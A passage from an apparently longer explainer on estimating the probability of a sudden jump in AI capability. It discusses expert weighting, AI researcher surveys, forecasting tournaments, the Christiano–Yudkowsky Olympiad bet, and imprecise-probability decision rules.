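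Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that weights experts by their measured performance. Each expert first answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, middle and high estimate, which the true value should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. The analyst then scores the expert on calibration, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, and on how narrow the expert's ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of these two scores, or zero if the calibration score is too low.

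This is an attractive answer to DeGroot's problem, because experts have to earn their influence. But test questions for a sudden AI jump are hard to find. If one expert gives jumps a 1% chance and another gives them 5%, it would take about 73 comparable cases, all without a jump, to favour the first expert by 20 to 1. AI Impacts studied only 38 trends from the whole history of technology, and any expert on the subject could look up the outcomes.

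Ann and Bill could instead test the experts on questions that will resolve soon, such as next year's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This would expose an expert who is wildly overconfident. But someone who always extends the current trend will do well on such questions until the year of a jump, so the test could favour experts who would fail to predict one. Dietrich and List also point out that if the weights in a linear pool vary between events, the pooled probabilities may no longer add up correctly. This limits a group's ability to give an economist more weight on world output and an engineer more weight on software.

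### Whether consensus is evidence

Averaging works well when people make independent mistakes, because those who are too high tend to cancel out those who are too low. If 100 experts made independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average would be a tenth of one expert's. It doesn't help with an error that they all share. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only

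n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 experts are worth fewer than five, and no number of additional experts could bring the total above five. Some correlation is very likely in a field as small as the study of AI jumps. Estimating it would normally require a record of past errors, which is also what accuracy weights lack.

Somebody also has to choose the experts. Suppose a panel has ten members, each of whom agrees with either Clara or Omar.

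| Panel | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Eight agree with Clara, two with Omar | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Two agree with Clara, eight with Omar | 40.2% | 28.5% |

An organiser acting in good faith might get the first panel by inviting mostly historians of technology, or the second by inviting mostly AI safety researchers. People who expect a dangerous jump have more reason to go into AI safety, so a survey of that field would partly measure who chose to join it. Deciding who counts as an expert is like choosing a reference class, and Ann and Bill could disagree about it for the same reasons.

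A consensus prior is therefore objective only in that anyone can check the arithmetic. The group still had to choose the members, the weights and the formula, and together these choices could move the result from 2.5% to 40.2% with no new information about AI.

The best defence of consensus is that, before they agree, members of a group can find mistakes in one another's reasons without waiting to see whether AI capability jumps. After another commenter pointed to early growth in world output, Christiano withdrew his claim that his test for fast takeoff exceeded any historical precedent. A critic of Sempere's sample gave reasons to doubt most of his 12 big discontinuities. Group members can also notice when someone has counted the same feature twice or changed the definition of a jump halfway through an argument.

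An agreement that survives this kind of criticism deserves more trust than one produced by averaging, especially if the critics wanted a different answer. It deserves even more if the group publishes its reasons, so that outsiders can look for mistakes the members missed. But people rarely challenge an assumption they all share. If everyone on a panel assumes that AI will develop like an ordinary industry, they may check each other's calculations carefully without ever asking anyone to defend the comparison. Even a panel that includes people who reject the comparison may find no mistake in Ann's reasoning or Bill's, because both can be coherent and fit all the evidence they have.

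## Whether surveys, debate and bets have narrowed expert disagreement

Several groups have tested whether experts agree more about advanced AI after answering surveys, being paid to debate or agreeing to bet. Most of these exercises were about the risk of catastrophe rather than a sudden jump in capability, but many participants disagreed for the same sort of reasons as Ann and Bill.

### Surveys of AI researchers

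AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Some questions asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 280 and 300 researchers answered each of these, and their median answers were almost the same as in the two earlier surveys.

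| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years of human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

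(The argument in the last row is that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.)

The 10% in the third row is the closest of these figures to a prior on fast takeoff. It is conditional on human-level AI already existing, so Ann and Bill can't adopt it directly. Someone who gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving at least two years before Ann and Bill's deadline would halve it to 5%, the probability at which their precaution breaks even.

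The median answers about how fast things would go after human-level AI stayed the same between 2022 and 2023. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date by which researchers as a group gave human-level AI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. This is reasonable if a year of better chatbots is strong evidence about when human-level AI will arrive but has a likelihood ratio near 1 for what happens after that. The medians may also have stayed the same because people who have no firm view tend to pick round numbers like 10% and 20%, and the median of many round numbers seldom moves.

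Experts can disagree widely even when their median forecast is stable. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16% and at least a quarter gave 19% or more. The group's average forecast for the date of human-level AI had a narrower confidence interval in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and not to "respondents' predictions converging". Many researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When asked how far they differed from a typical colleague about that date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

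The wording of the questions also had a large effect on the answers. Some respondents gave the probability of human-level AI by certain years, and their answers implied even odds in 34 years. Others gave the years by which the probability would reach certain levels, and their answers implied even odds in 17 years. Researchers also expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, far more than the factor of 42 between Ann's odds and Bill's. The estimates were much lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples.

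Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and they are experts in building AI, with no known skill at forecasting. Their medians can still serve as a consensus prior in the weak sense that anyone can look them up. But the respondents answered separately, without having to defend their numbers to one another, so a survey like this could record their disagreement but not reduce it.

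### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions about world events, and 80 specialists, mostly in particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before giving their last answers. FRI offered prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and for explanations that other people found persuasive.

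The specialists' final median probability of a catastrophe before 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 9%. The relative gap was wider for AI. The AI specialists gave it a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds during the months-long tournament, even among the most active.

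It is hard to say which group should have changed its forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, and a prize for persuasion rewards persuasive arguments whether or not they are sound. The superforecasters had earned their records on questions that resolved within a year or two. The specialists knew more about AI, but they may have been inclined from the start to think the threat serious, since they had chosen to study it.

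### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

FRI then tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the findings in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

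| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried group | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 333 |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

Each group's median moved towards the other's, but many participants said the discussions weren't the reason they changed their forecasts. With 11 people in each group, one or two changes of mind can shift a median noticeably. Even at the end, a sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the worried group's position.

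The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to opposing views couldn't explain the dispute. If it could, eight weeks of both should have changed participants' views much more. This seems right for these participants, but Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than a typical expert. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much Ann and Bill would learn from each other if neither had thought much about the subject.

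The participants also searched for cruxes (questions whose answers would move the two sides towards each other) that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Halving the gap would take fourteen independent cruxes of that strength.

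One reason is that different findings would change each side's mind. The worried group cared most about progress in making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. The sceptics wanted evidence of AI contributing to lethal technology or making harmful attempts to gain power.

The last row of the table shows much more agreement. It covers a longer period and a broader set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The main idea of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. Since both the period and the outcomes changed, we can't tell how much each contributed to the agreement. But the figures suggest that a good part of the dispute was about speed, so it closely resembles the one between Ann and Bill.

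The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to large animals after humans arrived, the comparison that most influenced Freitas-Groff's estimates. After eight weeks, the two sides had traced much of their disagreement to different reference classes and different levels of trust in theory, but they had found no way to settle which starting point was right.

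Karger, FRI's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that although both groups might be wrong, such exercises are useful because other people can compare their own views with the published numbers. Someone far more worried than the superforecasters can explain what she thinks they missed. This makes it easier to find out where people differ, which is often unclear in debates about AI policy.

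### Whether short-term accuracy identifies the better prior

Some of the tournament's questions had deadlines only a few years away, so FRI could later check whose forecasts were more accurate. By 2025 AI had advanced faster than most participants expected. For example, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours the specialists by a factor of 3.7.

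Across all the questions that had resolved, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, so their record gives no reason to think the specialists are more likely to be right about extinction. People who had forecast the near term well also didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than people who had forecast it badly. If they had, Ann and Bill could have used short-term accuracy to choose whose long-run views to follow, as in Cooke's method.

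FRI found that the median expert on its 2026 panel also seems to be underestimating how fast AI is improving. But Ann shouldn't raise her 1% just because experts' forecasts have been too slow. If AI improves steadily at twice the pace they expected, their forecasts will be badly wrong, but there may still have been no jump.

### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet

A bet has one advantage over a survey or a debate: both people have to agree in advance on what would count against them. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet in 2021, after arguing about takeoff for years. Their disagreement was large, but most of it was about what would happen just before the world changed radically.

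In his published exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky was happy to argue against slow takeoff on Christiano's world-output test if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He thought growth would stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". This prediction is definite and contradicts Christiano's, but the world it describes looks much like the early part of a slow takeoff until the last moment, and after that nobody would be alive to collect on a bet.

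Yudkowsky listed events that he thought more likely in Christiano's view of the world than in his own, such as ordinarily skilled programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect the salaries at all, and expected the training run only after people had already faced the main danger from AI. He offered a bet on economic growth that Yudkowsky would win if output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. But he admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

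Christiano also wanted Yudkowsky to name something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and other people didn't, so that he could earn credit for a surprising forecast. They found no clean example. Yudkowsky was confident about where AI would lead but thought most events along the way were hard to predict, so he had few strong opinions about the next five years. This left critics with little they could use to check his view in the meantime.

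The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano had some effect on its audience. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Metaculus forecasters lowered their probability for Christiano's version of slow takeoff by about 4 points, to 69%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. In a small poll where 1 meant full agreement with Christiano and 9 meant full agreement with Yudkowsky, the median rose from 5 to 7. Readers may have been responding to good arguments or to skilful ones, and neither figure shows that the two groups of supporters moved closer together.

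The online argument over Sempere's sample of technologies had a clearer outcome. His 24% for big jumps gave him and his critic a shared starting point, as Nanda had hoped such studies would, but they adjusted it in opposite directions for what they thought was special about AI. Sempere had raised his estimate for AI to 30%. His critic argued that the probability could be as low as 5%, partly because nobody could point to anything in AI like the new physics behind nuclear weapons. He added that researchers had worked on AI for 60 years and might already have found the easy improvements, and that a jump just as AI reaches human level is a narrower event than a jump at any time.

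### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found that they differed, though not by much, on whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The contest gives the world's best school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Metaculus put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this much too low and put it at 16% or more. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance of an AI system winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest. He gave only a 4% chance of one solving the hardest problem.

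Christiano calculated in advance how much evidence each outcome would provide. He gave an AI system an 8% chance of winning gold and Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so a win would favour Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of information. If no system won, the ratio would be only 1.1 in Christiano's favour (92% to 84%). Both men thought gold unlikely, so observers would have learned almost nothing from the more probable result. When a commenter suggested that most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%, Christiano said that this made him uneasy about the bet. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view, and his own forecast to be closer to even odds.

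In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both companies' systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its answers. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky accepted that an AI system had succeeded. It did so in December, when Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky had given no probability for that, so it did not count in Christiano's favour against him.

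Christiano first wrote that the ratio of 2 meant someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter objected that neither had spent long on the question and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's and was an imperfect test of their broader theories. He moved the advice from the main text to a footnote.

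He had also listed what the bet would not test. Olympiad mathematics had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so a surprise there was weak evidence about progress in crowded fields. Theorem proving was also not valuable enough to show whether companies invest heavily in important technology before it matures. These were the main points on which he and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, and they had been unable to find a bet on any of them.

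Even so, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff (here meaning a fast takeoff) from 30% to 50%. He thought it would suggest that social factors and engineering effort set the pace of AI more than the steady growth of models does. His figures imply a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Combined with the 8% chance he gave gold overall, they imply that gold was about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% likely if not. Failure to win gold would then have lowered his 30% only to about 28%.

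If Ann and Bill used the same ratio for a sudden jump, Ann would go from 1% to 2.3% and Bill from 30% to 50%. But they might reasonably use a ratio much closer to 1. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems were already solving problems of similar difficulty before the contest. Google announced in May that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad. A Google system had also scored 28 at the 2024 international contest, though with more time, so a score of 35 in 2025 meant solving one more problem. The third problem in 2025 was also unusually easy for its position. On this reading, Christiano's 8% was too low because he had underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the medal was little evidence of a jump.

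The strongest reply is that the method had changed. Google's 2024 system was specialised, while OpenAI said it had won gold with a general-purpose language model using no tools. If so, the model's abilities might extend well beyond contest mathematics. But the terms of the bet depended only on the score, not on how the system worked. In 2022, a commenter who had helped run a similar contest warned that a program built for geometry and a few other types of problem might win gold in a lucky year despite having little general ability.

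Forecasts of when AI would win a gold medal improved as the date approached. The median prediction was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Forecasters could adjust as AI systems solved harder problems each year. They have no similar partial results for a jump that might come only after AI takes over AI research, which may be why AI Impacts' medians for that period have hardly changed.

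A single bet with a ratio of 2 would do little to settle the disagreement between Ann and Bill, whose odds differ by a factor of 42. Bill would have to win between five and six independent bets of that strength in a row before an outside observer who started at 42 to 1 in Ann's favour found them equally credible. They would learn more from a question on which their forecasts differ more. When they split a jump into steps, Ann gave a 20% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research within ten years and Bill gave 70%. If it does, the result favours Bill by 3.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours Ann by about 2.7 to 1, so either outcome would be informative.

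If AI did take over nearly all AI research, though, Ann's probability of a jump by that route would rise to 5% and Bill's to 43%. They would then agree on the first step but still be 38 percentage points apart because they disagree about the other two.

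## Giving a range of priors, or refusing to give a number

Dana has to plan for a sudden jump and may find no mistake in either Ann's 1% or Bill's 30%. She could keep the whole range from 1% to 30% and check whether her decision depends on which number in it is right. Or she could conclude that no such number is good enough to use.

### Updating a whole set of priors

In robust Bayesian analysis, a statistician chooses a set of priors that all seem reasonable, applies Bayes' rule to each and checks whether they lead to the same conclusion. If Dana starts with every probability from 1% to 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes her range to 2.9% to 56%, just as it moved Ann and Bill. If she also doubts whether the evidence favours a jump at all, she can try every ratio from 1 to 3, which gives a range of 1% to 56%.

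The evidence has widened the set, but Dana may still be able to act on it. Suppose she is offered precautions with different costs, each of which would avert a loss of 100 units, as Ann and Bill's would.

| Cost | Worth buying above | Verdict of the priors from 2.9% to 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | All say buy |
| 10 | 10% | They split |
| 60 | 60% | All say don't buy |

Dana could have bought the cheapest precaution before she saw any evidence, because even Ann's 1% is above the 0.5% needed to justify it. The precaution that costs 10 would be worth buying under some of the priors but not others until the evidence had a likelihood ratio of at least 11, the ratio needed to raise the lowest prior from 1% to 10%.

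Some philosophers think that when evidence is weak, Dana's belief should be the whole set, which is then more than a check on the calculation. They call this kind of belief an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold an exact probability, while the committee as a whole represents one person's opinion.

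Elga (2010) rejects this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives an example that makes it attractive. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why anyone should think the next object is 54% likely to be toothpaste rather than 18%, and more thought doesn't seem to help. A range such as 10% to 80% seems a more honest answer.

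### When the priors disagree about what to do

Dana needs another rule to decide on the precaution that costs 10. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main rules of this kind.

The most cautious rule is Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which picks the option whose worst expected result across the set of priors is best. Buying costs Dana 10 whichever prior is right. Not buying costs her an expected 2.9 on the lowest prior and 56 on the highest, so under this rule she buys. It assumes she should plan as if an opponent could choose the prior. In a case like this only the highest prior matters, so Dana does what Bill would do and Ann's number has no influence.

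E-admissibility allows any option that is best on at least one prior in the set, so Dana may buy or not. The rule assumes that every prior in the set is good enough to act on, and it leaves her to decide on other grounds, such as which choice would be easier to reverse. It also rules out more options as evidence narrows the set, whereas Γ-maximin usually picks a single option even for someone who knows nothing.

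A looser rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single alternative is better on every prior. Troffaes shows how much the three rules can differ, using bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One of the bets pays 2.35 whatever happens. Γ-maximin picks it and maximality allows it, but E-admissibility excludes it, because at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected payoff. A person who takes the 2.35 gives up expected payoff to protect herself against her own uncertainty, and people will disagree about whether that is sensible or confused.

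### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities, though he leaves open whether two rational people could have different ones. His argument uses two bets on whether it will rain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Sally, who cares only about money, knows that someone will offer her A and then, right away, B. If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not it rains.

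Anyone with a single probability of rain would take at least one of them, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But suppose Sally's probability runs from 10% to 80%. Each bet is good on some of her priors and bad on others, so E-admissibility and maximality allow her to refuse A and then refuse B, even though taking both would guarantee her $5.

Elga considers several repairs. Sally could bet as if her probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then she would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is as precise as the single probability she was trying to avoid. She could narrow her range to 60–80% after refusing A, so that she takes B, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to take B if she refuses A. Elga answers that B offers the same gains and losses whether or not anyone offered her A, so if she cares only about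 money, it is odd that she should be rationally required to take B in one case and not in the other.

Elga later accepted that his argument fails against one rule, Γ-maximin. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he considers someone with a very wide range of probabilities who follows this rule. She foresees that if she takes bet A she will take bet B, and that if she refuses A she will refuse B. She is therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets.

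Elga also notes that the same rule can make a person pay to avoid relevant information. A puzzle of Roger White's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests how. Someone takes a sentence about which Sally knows nothing and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. They then paint over the heads and tails markings. Sally holds a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, so it is worth 50 cents to her. If she looks and sees the sentence, the coin has landed heads only if the sentence is true. She has no idea whether it is, so her probability of heads becomes the whole range from 0 to 100%. The same happens if she sees the denial. The ticket's worst expected value is then zero, so she would sell it for a penny, and knowing this in advance, she would pay not to look.

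Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They defend rules that merely permit Sally to refuse both bets. In practice, Sally can also avoid the loss by comparing whole plans, because she knows about both offers beforehand. Taking both bets beats refusing both by $5 on every prior in her set. This doesn't tell her what to do if she has already refused A and is now offered B, which is the case that interests Elga. But the benefit of comparing whole plans gives a planner like Dana a good reason to consider related precautions together.

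Bradley prefers sets of probabilities to single ones, but he came to largely negative conclusions when he applied them to climate policy. He called decisions under such severe uncertainty "inevitably difficult".

### Choosing the ends of the range

Dana still makes arbitrary choices when she uses a range, because she has to choose its ends. If she includes every prior from 0 to 100%, her range will still be 0 to 100% after any finite amount of evidence, because for every posterior there is some prior that leads to it. To learn anything from the evidence, she has to rule out some priors before she sees it.

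Her choice of range can change the decision. If she lowers the bottom of the range from 1% to 0.1%, the evidence raises that prior only to 0.3%, so the priors in her range no longer all support the precaution with a threshold of 0.5%. A bottom of 0.1% would not be an odd choice, since Davidson's preferred range for the chance of success in a first year of AI research also began at 0.1%. He chose that range by judgement.

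Choosing the ends of a range can still be easier than choosing a single number. If Dana follows Γ-maximin and the threshold is 10%, she should buy after seeing the evidence as long as the highest prior in her set is above about 3.6%. She only has to decide whether some prior above that level is reasonable, not whether Bill's 30% is too high.

She may also wonder why she should give the range exact endpoints when she wouldn't give an exact probability. She could use a set of possible ranges, but then she would need to say which ranges belong in it. If she instead weights each prior in the range, the weighted average is a single prior again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends stopping at the simplest description that is adequate. This is sensible, but someone who thinks a single number is adequate can follow the same advice.

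### Reporting ignorance separately

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report their ignorance separately from the evidence on each side. Suppose we have seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. We know that one of the six faces has a star, so what Lohn calls the "belief" in rolling a star is 17%. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the "plausibility" is four in six, or 67%. If we guess from the faces we have seen, the probability is one in three.

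Under this scheme, an expert who gives a catastrophe a 25% probability could mean very different things. She might put 25% on the evidence for it, 75% on the evidence against it and nothing on ignorance. Or she might put 0.1% on the evidence for it, 0.3% on the evidence against it and 99.6% on ignorance. The odds are three to one against in both cases, but Dana should expect the expert to change her mind much more readily in the second.

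The scheme still requires choices that affect the result. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's belief is treated as ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the rest is treated as evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that there are several ways to combine experts' judgments, and that belief and plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

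### The case for giving no number

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg think people should stop trying to give a probability for a sudden jump in AI capability. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and try hard to refute them. On this view, assigning a degree of confidence to a guess adds nothing to knowledge about AI.

They mainly object to comparing such guesses with measured frequencies. A charity can use trials to estimate how many deaths a thousand mosquito nets prevent. Someone else can guess the probability of an AI catastrophe and multiply it by the number of lives at stake. The second figure will often be larger, because the stakes can be as large as anyone likes to imagine. Both results look like the same sort of number, but only the charity's would have changed if the trials had gone differently.

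This is a good objection to setting the two figures side by side without comment. It is a weaker reason for having no probability at all, because measured frequencies also depend on somebody's choice of reference class. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, since anyone who predicts a discovery in detail has already made it. But Dana can estimate how likely a jump is without predicting its details. People in 1980 could have counted how often earlier technical records had jumped, even though nobody could have described the ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin.

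Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the narrower argument that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that nobody can justify to a sceptic. They have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they don't mind if companies or private donors use them. They see three ways to justify a probability.

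An inductive estimate uses past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none are similar enough to human extinction by AI. A deductive estimate uses a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but there is no comparable model for AI. That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In FRI's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

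Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records reveal almost nothing about rare events, so a good one may not make up for a missing explanation. They imagine a perfect forecaster and one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each needs about a hundred million forecasts before the perfect one is 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. This setup overstates the difficulty. Roughly a thousand forecasts would be enough if both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, but nobody has a thousand settled questions about comparably rare events in AI.

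The argument applies less strongly to a sudden jump than to extinction, because past jumps exist, even if people disagree about which ones resemble AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting benchmark scores and economic effects. But their point about extrapolation still matters. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives the example of a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far. That line would describe today's systems, but people are worried about later ones. Any base rate for a jump caused by automated research has the same weakness.

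They advise governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". For Dana, this means a policy must be worthwhile even at the lowest prior. If that prior is close to zero, she can never buy a precaution that only protects against a jump, however cheap it is. A reader of the essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. That is a reasonable principle for a ban on releasing AI models, but it is a much weaker argument against spending public money on a backup plan.

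### Replies to the refusal

People who defend numbers often say that acting already implies rough odds, as Nanda did with his example of a grant against nuclear war. This answers anyone who hopes to avoid the question by not giving a number. It can also reveal inconsistent choices. If Dana bought the precaution with a threshold of 10% but refused an equally reliable one with a threshold of 0.5%, she would need to explain why.

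But her choices reveal much less than a prior. If she buys at 0.5% and refuses at 10%, we learn only that she acts like someone whose prior is between those figures. She may also have refused because she doubted the precaution would work or thought she had no authority to buy it. Or she may be undecided. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two options will switch for a small discount, while someone who can't compare them may not. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, adds that making a person name a number doesn't give her a reason for the 0.8 she names. So the reply shows that Dana can't escape the decision, but it doesn't give her a number she could defend to the public.

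Another reply is that people can criticize a stated number. This should appeal to Popperians, who think knowledge grows through criticism. Once Bill says 30%, Ann can ask what yearly rate he has in mind, which past cases he counted and whether he used the same feature of AI twice. The reply works well when Bill gives his reasons, but a bare 30% gives Ann little to criticize, and one outcome can't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasters should explain their process and evidence, and that policymakers should ignore surveys that only add up researchers' numbers.

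Finally, a vague word can hide how likely someone thinks an event is. Ann and Bill could both sign a statement that a sudden jump is "a real possibility" and never discover that their odds differ by a factor of 42. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people dropped the numbers and spoke bluntly. They point out that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, a figure that astonished experts. They take this as evidence that most people can't interpret such numbers. But if she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she put the chance of disaster at 15%.

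This reply doesn't work against someone who replaces the number with a policy instead of a word. If Dana can find a precaution that is worth taking at both 0.1% and 30%, she doesn't have to say how likely a jump is. She needs to estimate the probability only if such precautions are too weak for the upper end of her range.
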